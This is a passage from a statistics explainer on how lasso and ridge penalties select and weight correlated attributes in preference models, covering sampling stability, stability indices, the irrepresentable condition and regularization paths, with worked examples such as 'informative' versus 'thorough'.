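When every weight is zero, the residual covariances equal the label covariances, so all the weights stay at zero while $\lambda$ is at least the largest $|c_j|$. Just below that value, the attribute with the largest absolute label covariance enters the model. Breheny points out in University of Iowa lecture slides that forward selection, an older method that adds one variable at a time, starts with the same variable.

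For a logistic preference model without an intercept, the rule about the first attribute holds exactly. The residual covariance becomes

$$r_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i d_{ij}\,(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice. When all weights are zero, every $p_i$ is one half, so $r_j=c_j/2$. The attribute with the largest $|c_j|$ still enters first, but at half the value of $\lambda$. As long as the weights are small, the rest of the squared-error calculation carries over approximately. A $\lambda$ of 0.20 in the examples corresponds to about 0.10 in the logistic objective, and the logistic weights are about twice as large.

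The two methods can differ after the first step. Forward selection immediately gives "informative" its full least-squares weight of 0.50, while LARS increases the weight gradually. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) describes the weight as growing until another attribute has the same correlation with the residual, after which the two weights move together. With one modification to handle weights that return to zero, LARS gives exactly the lasso solutions.

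In the running example, each 0.1 of weight on "informative" lowers its residual covariance by 0.1 and that of "thorough" by 0.095, so the initial gap of 0.02 between them shrinks by only 0.005. The two covariances become equal when the weight on "informative" reaches 0.40. Both are then 0.10, which is the threshold from the entry rule.

A weaker attribute can enter before "thorough" does. Suppose "polite" has a label covariance of only 0.15 and no correlation with the other two attributes. The growing weight on "informative" doesn't change the residual covariance of "polite", so "polite" enters when $\lambda$ falls below 0.15. "Thorough" has more than three times the label covariance but enters later, at $\lambda = 0.10$. Ranking the attributes' importance by order of entry would therefore put "polite" above "thorough".

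### How a squared penalty divides the weight

With a ridge penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, the optimality condition becomes $r_j=\mu w_j$ for every attribute. The first small amount of weight now adds almost nothing to the penalty, because the slope of a square is zero at zero, so any attribute with a nonzero residual covariance gets some weight. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) shows in a side-by-side comparison that ridge weights all become nonzero at once as the penalty relaxes from its maximum, while lasso weights do so one at a time.

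Ridge also makes it expensive to concentrate the weight. In the table of splits, (0.30, 0) has a sum of squares of 0.090 and (0.15, 0.15) has 0.045, so identical attributes share the weight equally. Kremers's ridge fit gave the original predictor and its copy 0.345 each. In the running example, the difference between the two ridge weights is

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho+\mu}.$$

A ridge penalty with $\mu\approx1.32$ brings the total weight down to 0.30, the same as in the L1 fit at $\lambda=0.20$. The ridge weights are 0.157 and 0.143, compared with 0.30 and 0 under the L1 penalty and 0.451 and 0.051 with no penalty. The ridge weights are nearly equal mostly because of the penalty, so they are no better evidence that people value the two attributes equally than the L1 weights are that people value only one.

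The difference between the penalties also has a geometric explanation, on a plane whose axes are the weights on "informative" and "thorough." Points with the same sum of absolute weights form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and points with the same sum of squared weights form a circle. Points with equal misfit form a curve around the unpenalized solution. The penalized solution is the point where the smallest such curve touches the diamond or the circle.

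For identical attributes, these curves are straight lines parallel to one side of the diamond. A line can touch the diamond along that entire side, so every same-sign split is a solution, but it touches the circle at only one point, where the weights are equal. At a correlation of 0.95, the curves are long, thin ellipses nearly parallel to the side. They touch the diamond at a single point, which can be a corner or somewhere along the side. According to the NYU slides, small changes in the data can move that point a long way.

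In the running example, the alternatives have objective values close to that of the corner solution. At $\lambda=0.20$, the corner solution, with a weight of 0.30 on "informative", has a value of 0.4550. Giving each attribute 0.15 raises this only to 0.4569, and the best model that uses "thorough" alone has a value of 0.4608. By comparison, setting both weights to zero gives 0.5.

### Two equally good proxies

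In the running example, the two attributes differ in their covariance with the label from the start. But researchers have long observed that the lasso tends to select one variable from a highly correlated group even when none has an obvious advantage. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) lists ten earlier works that noted this without proving it, including *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005), and proves a version of it for a simple case with three observed variables.

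In their setting, an outcome depends on a hidden variable $Z$ and an observed variable $X_3$:

$$y=\beta_Z Z+X_3+\varepsilon.$$

The analyst observes two proxies for $Z$, $X_1=Z+\zeta_1$ and $X_2=Z+\zeta_2$, but not $Z$ itself. In a preference model, $Z$ could be a response's actual usefulness, with "informative" and "thorough" as the proxies and "polite" as $X_3$. The theorem assumes the following.

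- $Z$, $X_3$, $\varepsilon$, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are independent normal variables with mean zero, and $Z$ and $X_3$ have variance 1.
- The errors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ have the same variance, $10/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so the correlation between the proxies approaches 1 as the sample grows.
- The coefficient $\beta_Z$ is above 1, but only by an amount within a range that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.
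- The sample is large enough, and the analyst puts all three observed variables on a common scale before fitting a lasso with squared error.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that the first two variables to enter are $X_1$ followed by $X_3$ with probability at least

$$\frac12-C\,\mathrm{Var}(y)^{7/2}\,\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{n^{1/4}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The proxies are interchangeable, so the same bound holds for $X_2$ followed by $X_3$. In a large enough sample, each proxy therefore has a chance of nearly one half of entering first, and the other almost always stays out until $X_3$ has entered. A single fit in that range of $\lambda$ contains one proxy and $X_3$. (Refitting on many subsamples would divide the selections between the proxies, the problem known as vote splitting.)

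The entry rule helps explain the assumptions. The proxies are equally good in the population, so any gap between their label covariances is due to chance and shrinks as the sample grows. If the correlation stayed at 0.95, the second proxy would enter almost immediately after the first in a large enough sample. Faletto and Bien let the correlation approach 1, so division by $1-\rho$ magnifies the shrinking gap enough to keep the second proxy out. The limit on $\beta_Z$ ensures that $X_3$ can enter before the second proxy. Faletto and Bien note that if $Z$ is much more important than $X_3$, the two proxies may be the best pair of variables for prediction, and the result no longer holds. Similarly, if "polite" had a label covariance of 0.05 in the running example, it would enter after "thorough".

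Theorem 1's conditions on $n$ require more than 44,000 observations even when $\varepsilon$ is negligible, and at that size the proxies have a correlation of about 0.986. The error term also shrinks slowly. Apart from the constant and the variance of $y$, it is 2.4 at 44,000 observations and 1.6 at a million. The theorem also assumes a continuous outcome, whereas a preference is a choice between two responses. It shows that the tendency is real and when to expect it, but it gives no usable probability for a dataset like the 15,000 pairs of Sharma and colleagues.

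### In what sense the choice is arbitrary

When correlated attributes are not identical, the data and $\lambda$ fully determine the selection, so refitting the running example will give "informative" again. When the attributes are identical, the selection is arbitrary and depends on the solver or the order of the columns. Textbooks and papers often use "arbitrary" more broadly. Guestrin (2022), in *lasso regression*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, applies the word to groups of highly correlated features, and *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* does the same.

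The selection is arbitrary in a different sense, because the gap that decides it may not come from a difference in what people value. The gap may be due to chance, and another sample of pairs could then reverse it. It may also come from the scoring. Suppose people care only about usefulness, which neither attribute name describes exactly. If the "informative" scores have a correlation of 0.995 with usefulness and the "thorough" scores 0.955, with independent errors, then the correlation between the two attributes is 0.995 × 0.955 ≈ 0.95. If the label covariance of "informative" is 0.50, that of "thorough" is 0.50 × 0.955/0.995 ≈ 0.48.

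These numbers are the same as in the running example, but here the penalty keeps "informative" only because the judge's scores for it happen to track usefulness more closely. Removing the penalty would not reveal this, because the unpenalized weights of 0.451 and 0.051 would still suggest that people value informativeness about nine times as much as thoroughness.

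## How the selected attributes change from sample to sample

In the running example, "informative" enters the model before "thorough" because its label covariance is higher (0.50 versus 0.48). Both numbers are averages over one set of pairs, so another set from the same people would give slightly different values and could reverse the order. How often the order reverses depends on the true gap between the covariances, the number of pairs and the correlation between the two attributes.

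### The chance that the weaker attribute enters first

The gap between the two label covariances in a sample is

$$c_1-c_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(d_{i1}-d_{i2}).$$

This is an average of $n$ terms, so its standard error is the standard deviation of one term divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Since $y_i$ is +1 or −1, squaring a term removes the label, and the mean square of $d_{i1}-d_{i2}$ for standardized attributes is $1+1-2\rho=2(1-\rho)$. Let $\delta$ be the true gap, the one an unlimited supply of pairs would show. The variance of a term is $2(1-\rho)-\delta^2$, and $\delta^2$ is negligible here. In a reasonably large sample, the gap therefore follows a roughly normal distribution with mean $\delta$ and standard error $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}$. "Thorough" enters first when the sample gap is negative, which has probability

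$$P(\text{weaker attribute enters first})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, that both label covariances are clearly positive, and that the analyst keeps the same scale for each attribute in every sample. It applies equally to a logistic preference model without an intercept, where the largest label covariance also determines which attribute enters first. The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.95.

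| True gap | 250 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 4,000 pairs | 15,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Simpler scores show where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose a judge answers only +1 or −1 on each attribute, with both answers equally common. A correlation of 0.95 then means the answers for "informative" and "thorough" differ in 2.5% of pairs, or 25 out of 1,000. The other 975 pairs add the same amount to both label covariances, so only those 25 determine which attribute enters first. A true gap of 0.01 means people side with "informative" in 60% of such pairs. The chance that they side with "thorough" in at least 13 of the 25 is 15%, close to the 16% from the formula.

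If the true gap between two attributes' label covariances is zero, as with two equally good proxies for usefulness, no amount of data will make their order consistent from sample to sample. More data makes both covariance estimates more precise, but the sample gap is still as likely to be negative as positive.

It may seem odd that for a fixed gap, a higher correlation makes the order more predictable. With a gap of 0.01 and 1,000 pairs, the weaker of two uncorrelated attributes leads 41% of the time, compared with 16% at a correlation of 0.95. Correlated attributes share most of their sampling error, which cancels when we subtract one label covariance from the other. But the order hardly matters for uncorrelated attributes, because both enter at nearly the same penalty strength. For correlated attributes, the entry rule divides the gap by $1-\rho$ to give the distance between the two entry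 points. Dividing the standard error of the gap in the same way gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-\rho)}}.$$

With 1,000 pairs, the error in the distance to the second entry point is 0.045 for uncorrelated attributes and 0.20 at a correlation of 0.95. An error of 0.20 is very large, since "informative" enters at a $\lambda$ of about 0.50.

At a single $\lambda$, the model can select either attribute alone or both, depending on the sample. At $\lambda=0.20$, it selects only the attribute with the larger label covariance if the two covariances differ by more than about 0.015, and otherwise it selects both. The table shows how often each result occurs when the larger covariance is fixed at 0.50 and the correlation between the attributes at 0.95. Both values would vary a little in real samples, so the percentages are approximate.

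| True gap | Pairs | Only "informative" | Only "thorough" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 250 | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 69% | under 0.1% | 31% |
| 0.02 | 4,000 | 84% | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 0 | 250 | 23% | 23% | 55% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 7% | 7% | 87% |
| 0 | 4,000 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

With a true gap of 0.02, a complete swap is rare even at 250 pairs. Usually, the change is that the model selects "thorough" in some samples and not in others. With no true gap, a complete swap is common in small samples but rare in large ones, where the model selects both attributes, though either is equally likely to enter first.

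### Ten parts of one housing survey

Real datasets have many more than two variables, and most of their correlations are below 0.95. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, tested how much a lasso changes from sample to sample in such a dataset. They used 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey and predicted the logarithm of each home's value from 150 characteristics, plus 12 indicators for missing answers. They chose $\lambda$ by fitting the lasso to a random tenth of the homes and measuring its accuracy on the rest. Then they randomly divided all the homes into ten parts of about 5,180 each and fitted a lasso to each part with that $\lambda$.

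The selected variables differed from part to part, but predictive accuracy barely changed. Variables that can substitute for each other give similar predictions, so you cannot tell from accuracy that the selection has changed. Mullainathan and Spiess kept $\lambda$ fixed across the parts so that differences in $\lambda$ could not explain the differences in selection. They add that choosing $\lambda$ separately for each part would give similar results.

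Some of the variation would occur even if the attributes were uncorrelated. Suppose "polite" has a true label covariance of 0.15 and no correlation with other attributes. At $\lambda=0.20$, a lasso fitted to unlimited data would leave it out. With 250 pairs, its sample label covariance has a standard error of about 0.06, so the covariance exceeds 0.20 and "polite" enters the model in about 21% of samples. With 1,000 pairs, it enters in about 5%. Any variable whose residual covariance is close to $\lambda$ will be selected in some samples and not in others.

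Comparing refits can help separate the two causes. If "informative" and "thorough" are substitutes, refits that select one will tend to omit the other. If "polite" is merely close to the threshold, whether it is selected will depend little on which other attributes the model contains. Selection frequencies for single attributes don't show this difference, so it is also useful to count how often each pair of attributes is selected together.

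Redundant variables can be useful for prediction. Mullainathan and Spiess typically include coarse measures alongside detailed ones, such as census regions alongside states, because a penalized model would otherwise need many small weights to reproduce a regional pattern, and each would add to the penalty. The penalty favours a composite such as "overall quality" in a preference model for the same reason. However, an analyst who wants to interpret the weights has a reason to avoid these variables.

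### Uniform stability

A theorem appears to rule out any stable version of the lasso, but it uses "stable" in a strict sense. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, use a definition called uniform stability, which concerns the effect of deleting one observation. Let $\ell(S,z)$ be the loss at a test point $z$ of the model trained on dataset $S$, and let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the same dataset without observation $i$. An algorithm has a uniform stability bound of $\beta_n$ if

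$$\big|\ell(S,z)-\ell(S^{\setminus i},z)\big|\le\beta_n$$

for every dataset $S$ of $n$ observations, every $i$ and every $z$. For ridge regression, $\beta_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so doubling the data halves the most that a single observation can change any prediction's loss.

The lasso has no such guarantee. Xu and colleagues define an algorithm's trivial bound as the largest loss it can have on a test point labelled zero, over all possible training sets. They prove that the lasso's uniform stability bound is at least as large as its trivial bound with half the number of attributes. The trivial bound does not shrink as the dataset grows, so in the worst case, more data does not reduce the effect of a single observation.

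Their proof duplicates every attribute. A version with one attribute and its copy shows the idea:

1. Take a dataset in which "informative" and "thorough" are identical, and the best total weight is 0.30.
2. Add one observation with a difference of 0 on "informative", a difference of 3 on "thorough", and a label of 0. (Regression allows this label, although a person who must choose one response never produces it.)
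3. A model with 0.30 on "informative" predicts 0 for the new observation, which is exactly right, so these weights are optimal.
4. Delete the new observation. A weight of 0.30 on "thorough" is now optimal too, and a model with that weight predicts 0.9 for the deleted observation.

The example doesn't depend on a tie between the two attributes. They are again tied in the last step, so the solver could have kept the weight on "informative" there. But if we multiply the values of "thorough" by a number very slightly above 1, the L1 penalty puts all the weight on "thorough" without the extra observation and nearly all of it on "informative" with the observation.

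The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that the selected set is unstable in any particular dataset. In the calculation above, the weaker attribute has only a 2% chance of leading with 4,000 pairs and a gap of 0.01. The proof also relies on a test point at which two attributes differ even though they agree everywhere else. Predictions can still be very accurate on average, and the same paper proves that the lasso's average error approaches that of the best linear model as the data grow, provided the penalty shrinks slowly enough.

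*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012), by the same three researchers, extended the result from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general. Replacing the L1 penalty with another method that produces equally sparse models would therefore not give uniform stability. Ridge regression is uniformly stable, but it keeps every attribute.

### Measuring stability across refits

What an analyst usually wants to know is how much the selected set changes in their own data. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, define the stability of a selection method as its capacity to identify the same variables consistently across training sets from the same distribution. Collecting several new datasets is expensive, so analysts commonly draw bootstrap samples instead, which are random draws with replacement from the data they have. (Refitting on random halves of the data can also serve as a rule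 for choosing attributes, known as stability selection.)

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 existing measures of stability and found that none had all five properties they considered necessary. Some measures require every refit to select the same number of attributes, but the number the lasso selects varies. Others rise as the selected sets get larger, because larger sets overlap more by chance.

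Their own index avoids both problems. Suppose an analyst refits the model $M$ times with $p$ candidate attributes. Let $f_j$ be the selection frequency of attribute $j$ and $\bar{k}$ the average number of attributes selected. The index is

$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{M}{M-1}f_j(1-f_j)}{\frac{\bar{k}}{p}\left(1-\frac{\bar{k}}{p}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance of the selections, which is zero when every attribute appears in all refits or in none. The denominator is the variance we would expect if each refit picked its attributes at random. The index is therefore 1 when all refits select the same attributes and averages 0 when they select at random. It can be slightly negative, down to $-1/(M-1)$.

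The table shows five invented refits with six candidate attributes.

| Refit | Informative | Thorough | Polite | Truthful | Concise | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | | yes | yes | | |
| 2 | | yes | yes | yes | | |
| 3 | yes | | yes | yes | | |
| 4 | | yes | yes | | yes | |
| 5 | yes | | yes | yes | | |
| Selection frequency | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Variance of selection | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

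The variances sum to 1.00, so the numerator is 1.00/6 ≈ 0.167. Each refit selects three of the six attributes, so the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The index is 1 − 0.167/0.25 ≈ 0.33. Counting overlaps gives the same number. Two refits share 2 attributes on average, while random sets of this size would share 1.5 on average and identical sets would share 3, so the index is (2 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.5) ≈ 0.33.

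When there are two categories, here selected and not selected, the index equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters. Nogueira and colleagues use kappa's usual scale, on which a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. The confidence interval they derive runs from about −0.03 to 0.70 for the five refits, which covers everything from random selection to fairly good agreement. Five refits are too few to measure stability precisely, and running more is practical because refitting a model with a few dozen attributes takes little computing time.

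The index counts a swap between two near-synonyms as a full disagreement. In the example, every refit selects either "informative" or "thorough" but never both. If we treat them as one attribute, the index rises from 0.33 to 0.67, so half of the measured instability comes from the swap. An analyst could reasonably report both numbers. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes reporting several stable models instead of one, together with a list of substitutes, which are variables that can replace each other and give an equivalent model. Its example has four features that form two redundant pairs. The natural output is then four models, each with one feature from the first pair and one from the second.

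A high index does not show that the selection is correct. Nouraie and colleagues point out that when an irrelevant variable is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may be unable to tell them apart however much data there is. Suppose that only "informative" and "polite" affect people's choices, that they are uncorrelated, and that each has a label covariance of 0.30. A third attribute, "impressive", has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with both. Its label covariance is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.36, the largest of the three, so it enters first. It also stays in the model. If the other two attributes had weights of $0.30-\lambda$ and "impressive" had none, its residual covariance would be

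$$0.36-2(0.6)(0.30-\lambda)=1.2\lambda,$$

which is always above $\lambda$. With enough data, the model would select "impressive" in nearly every refit at any given $\lambda$ below 0.36.

### A preference model refitted on human choices

Sharma and colleagues built a preference model from named attributes and, unusually, checked how it changed with the data. To find out whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, they used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. Their main text mentions 23 attributes and their appendix lists 24, perhaps because the main text counts two attributes about agreeing with the user as one. The model's accuracy was 71.3% on 1,000 held-out pairs, so its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the difference in accuracy between it and the neural preference model.

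No single attribute had a large effect. With everything else equal, the strongest attributes changed the probability that a response wins by up to about six percentage points. These included matching the user's beliefs and being authoritative.

The result about beliefs combines two attributes: whether a response agrees with preferences, biases and beliefs that the user states explicitly, and whether it agrees with those that the user implies. Sharma and colleagues used a Bayesian fit, which produces a distribution of plausible weights called the posterior, and drew 6,000 sets of weights from it. In sets where one of these two attributes had a high weight, the other tended to have a low one. The correlation was −0.3, the strongest negative correlation between any two weights. The researchers concluded that the separate effects might be unreliable and reported a combined effect.

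This correlation of −0.3 is mild compared with the running example. In a regression with two attributes and no prior, the correlation between the estimated weights is minus the correlation between the attributes, so two attributes with a correlation of 0.95 would have weights with a correlation of −0.95. The other attributes and the prior complicate the comparison, but −0.3 still suggests far less overlap. The weights of "informative" and "rigorous", which were both on the list, had a weaker negative correlation than those of the two agreement attributes. Near-synonyms do not always get nearly interchangeable scores, at least when a judge compares two responses on one attribute at a time and can declare a tie.

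Sharma and colleagues then refitted the model on six subsets of the data, each leaving out a random sixth. They reasoned that if attributes were highly correlated, their effects would fluctuate a lot between subsets, but the effects were broadly consistent. They also refitted the model with individual attributes removed, which changed some of the remaining effects but not the general trends. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive attributes in all of these checks, though authoritativeness was more predictive in some conditions.

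The six subsets are a weaker test than the ten parts of the housing survey, because any two of them share at least 80% of their pairs. If we approximate each weight by an average over pairs, the differences between the weights fitted on two subsets are at most about 45% as large as between two independent samples of the same size. Results that are consistent across the subsets could therefore change more in a new dataset. Still, with 15,000 pairs and only moderate overlap between attributes, the sampling formula also predicts fairly stable results, so the finding is believable.

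### Posterior medians and the L1 estimate

The refits by Sharma and colleagues show how much the weights changed, but not how much a selected set of attributes would have changed. The L1 estimate is the mode, or highest point, of the posterior under their Laplace prior, whose scale they chose for its accuracy on held-out data. They reported the median, which has half of the posterior probability on either side.

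The prior's peak at zero often puts the posterior mode at exactly zero. The posterior median has half the distribution on each side, so a peak at zero is not enough to put it there. In a model with one attribute, 15,000 pairs and attribute differences of variance 1, the weight's standard error without the prior is $s\approx2/\sqrt{15{,}000}\approx0.016$. The mode is the unpenalized estimate moved towards zero by $s^2/b\approx0.027$, where $b=0.01$ is the scale of the prior, or exactly zero if the estimate is within 0.027 of zero.

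| Unpenalized estimate | Posterior mode (L1 estimate) | Posterior median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

The two estimates in the table differ by one standard error, which is ordinary variation between samples. With that change, the median moves from one small number to another, but the L1 estimate goes from zero to nonzero, so the attribute becomes selected. The medians can therefore look stable across refits even if the selected set would have changed several times.

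This probably makes little difference for the leading attributes. An effect of six percentage points corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, nine times the cutoff of 0.027, so an L1-penalized fit with the same $\lambda$ would most likely have selected those attributes in every refit. The changes would have been among attributes with small effects. A penalty strong enough to reduce 24 attributes to five or six could have dropped more of them in some refits.

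The posterior also showed a correlation of −0.3 between the two agreement weights, which was a warning. An L1 fit would not have shown this correlation because it returns only one set of weights.

### Counting independent pairs

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between pairs of baby names, numbers or fictional cities, and fitted a logistic regression on features such as length, popularity and the share of vowels. Many of the features are strongly correlated, such as a name's popularity in 2000 and its popularity in 2020. Blumer and colleagues warn that a coefficient may be close to zero because the weight has moved to a correlated feature, and they check their coefficients with minimal pairs.

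Each of Blumer and colleagues' main datasets has 20,000 comparisons but only 200 distinct pairs, each shown in both orders with 50 wordings of the question. If a model mostly gives the same answer about a pair whatever the wording, the $n$ in the sampling formula is much closer to 200 than to 20,000. With a true gap of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.95, the weaker feature enters first 33% of the time when $n$ is 200, and almost never when $n$ is 20,000. Blumer and colleagues account for this repetition in their significance tests for win rates by counting each pair once.

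Human preference data can have the same problem when one person judges many pairs, or when many pairs answer the same question. Resampling individual pairs would then make the selected set look more stable than it is, because pairs from the same person or question would appear in nearly every refit. Mullainathan and Spiess recommend keeping related observations together when dividing data for cross-validation, and the same precaution makes sense for resampling. An analyst should resample whole annotators to learn whether "informative" would still be selected with different annotators, and resample whole questions to learn whether it would still be selected with different questions.

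## How the selected attributes change with the penalty strength

Most of the examples so far have used $\lambda=0.20$, but an analyst has to choose $\lambda$, and the same data can give different explanations at different values. The regularization path is the set of fitted weights at every $\lambda$, from the value at which all weights are zero down to $\lambda=0$.

### What enters and what leaves

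The path starts where $\lambda$ equals the largest absolute covariance between any attribute and the label, and the attribute with that covariance enters first. With squared error, the weights then change linearly as $\lambda$ decreases, until either the residual covariance of an excluded attribute reaches $\lambda$ in absolute value and that attribute enters, or a weight returns to zero and its attribute leaves. In a logistic preference model, the weights follow curves, but attributes enter and leave under the same conditions.

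*Least Angle Regression* traces the path for a study of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables to predict disease progression a year later. Body mass index enters first. The blood measurement S3 enters fourth, leaves after all ten variables are in the model, and returns one step later. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* attributes this to S4, another blood measurement, which has a strong negative correlation with S3. When S4 enters, the weight on S3 turns back towards zero and eventually changes sign. The penalty strength therefore determines whether a high S3 appears to go with faster or slower progression.

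### A composite attribute that enters first

Suppose people choose between responses only on accuracy and clarity. "Accurate" and "clear" are uncorrelated, and each has a true weight of 0.3. A third attribute, "overall quality", has a true weight of zero but a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others. With unlimited data, the covariance with the label is 0.30 for "accurate" and "clear" and 0.36 for "overall quality". These are the same values as in the earlier example, where "impressive" entered the model first and stayed in it.

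"Overall quality" enters when $\lambda$ falls below 0.36, with a weight of $0.36-\lambda$. The residual covariance of "accurate" is then

$$0.30-0.6(0.36-\lambda)=0.084+0.6\lambda,$$

and the same holds for "clear". This equals $\lambda$ at 0.21, so both enter there. Between 0.21 and 0.36, the model selects only the attribute that has no effect on people's choices.

Below 0.21, all three residual covariances must equal $\lambda$. Writing $w$ for the weight on each real attribute and $w_q$ for the weight on "overall quality", the conditions are

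$$0.30-w-0.6\,w_q=\lambda,\qquad 0.36-w_q-1.2\,w=\lambda.$$

Their solution is $w\approx0.3-1.43\lambda$ and $w_q\approx0.71\lambda$.

| λ | Weight on "accurate" | Weight on "clear" | Weight on "overall quality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

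An analyst who used $\lambda=0.25$ would report that people respond to overall quality. At $\lambda=0.17$, the analyst would report three attributes, with overall quality the most important. At $\lambda=0.10$, the analyst would report the same three, with overall quality the least important. The weight on overall quality reaches zero only when there is no penalty.

Predictive accuracy falls only slightly when the selected attributes or their weights differ from the true ones. If the differences follow a joint normal distribution, "overall quality" alone identifies the preferred response about 64% of the time, compared with 67% for the true weights. At $\lambda=0.10$, the model with all three attributes is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the best possible accuracy.

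### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when a lasso can find the right attributes given enough data. Call an attribute relevant if its true weight is not zero. Their irrepresentable condition requires that, for every irrelevant attribute,

$$\big|C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{\text{rel}})\big|<1.$$

Here $C_{11}$ is the correlation matrix of the relevant attributes, $C_{21}$ contains the correlations between irrelevant and relevant attributes, and $\mathrm{sign}(w_{\text{rel}})$ lists the signs of the true weights. The product $C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients from regressing each irrelevant attribute on the relevant ones. The condition therefore limits how much of an irrelevant attribute the relevant ones can reproduce, when each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of the matching true weight.

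In the example, "accurate" and "clear" are uncorrelated, so $C_{11}$ is the identity matrix. $C_{21}$ is (0.6, 0.6) and both signs are positive, which gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. This is above the limit of 1, so the condition fails.

The number 1.2 also measures the composite's advantage under the penalty, since one unit of weight on "overall quality" has roughly the same effect as 1.2 units on its parts. Zhao and Yu describe the problem as compensation, in which the L1 penalty shrinks the relevant weights too far and a correlated irrelevant attribute makes up for part of the shrinkage.

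Zhao and Yu prove two results for a fixed number of attributes. If the left side stays below 1 by a fixed margin and $\lambda$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the probability that the lasso selects the right attributes with the right signs approaches 1. If the condition keeps failing as the data grow, that probability does not approach 1, even if the analyst could pick the best $\lambda$ for each sample.

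They illustrate this with 1,000 simulated observations and a third variable that is the sum of two thirds of the first, two thirds of the second and some noise. When the true weights are 2 and 3, the left side is 4/3, and the lasso selects the irrelevant third variable first and never drops it. When the true weights are −2 and 3, the two terms cancel, and the lasso excludes the third variable over part of the path. A composite is therefore most troublesome when people like all of its parts, as they presumably do with "overall quality".

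High correlations do not by themselves violate the condition. If $q$ relevant attributes have positive weights and a correlation of $r$ with each other, and an irrelevant attribute has a positive correlation of $a$ with each of them, the left side is

$$\frac{qa}{1+(q-1)r}.$$

When $a=r$, the left side is below 1 for any correlation below 1, so the condition would still hold if a halo effect raised every correlation to the same level. The condition fails when the irrelevant attribute is sufficiently more correlated with the relevant attributes than they are with each other, as composites tend to be. If "accurate" and "clear" had a correlation of 0.3, the left side would be 1.2/1.3 ≈ 0.92 and the condition would hold. For the composite of six independent skills, the left side is 6 × 0.41 ≈ 2.45, so the condition fails.

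Zhao and Yu also checked how often the condition holds in randomly generated correlation matrices when all true weights are positive. With 32 variables, it held 83% of the time when four were relevant, 22% when eight were, and 1.3% when sixteen were. Correlations among real attributes are not random, so these percentages do not apply directly to preference models. But they suggest that the condition is much easier to meet if people attend to only a few attributes. Preference data alone are not enough to determine whether people do this.

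### Systematic error and chance

*Accept-Reject Lasso* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes the lasso's selection among highly correlated features as often arbitrary. This description fits two equally good proxies, each of which enters first about half the time. But "overall quality" enters first in about 97% of samples with 1,000 pairs and in practically all samples with 4,000, so refitting the model would seem to confirm the misleading answer.

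By contrast, the condition would hold for "informative" and "thorough" if people valued only informativeness. The left side would be 0.95, just under the limit, so a large enough dataset and a well-chosen $\lambda$ would single out "informative" despite their much higher correlation.

At very small values of $\lambda$, sampling error matters as much as the penalty. Suppose the sample label covariances of "accurate" and "clear" are exactly 0.30, but that of "overall quality" is 0.35 instead of 0.36, an ordinary deviation with 1,000 pairs. "Overall quality" still enters first, leaves when $\lambda$ falls to 0.05, and returns with a negative weight below about 0.005. Between those two values, the model selects only "accurate" and "clear", which is the correct pair. If the sample value is 0.37 instead, "overall quality" never leaves. Deviations in the two directions are about equally likely,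 so the correct pair appears somewhere on the path in only about half of samples. A larger dataset does not raise that share, and it narrows the range of $\lambda$ where the correct pair appears.

### Choosing λ for prediction

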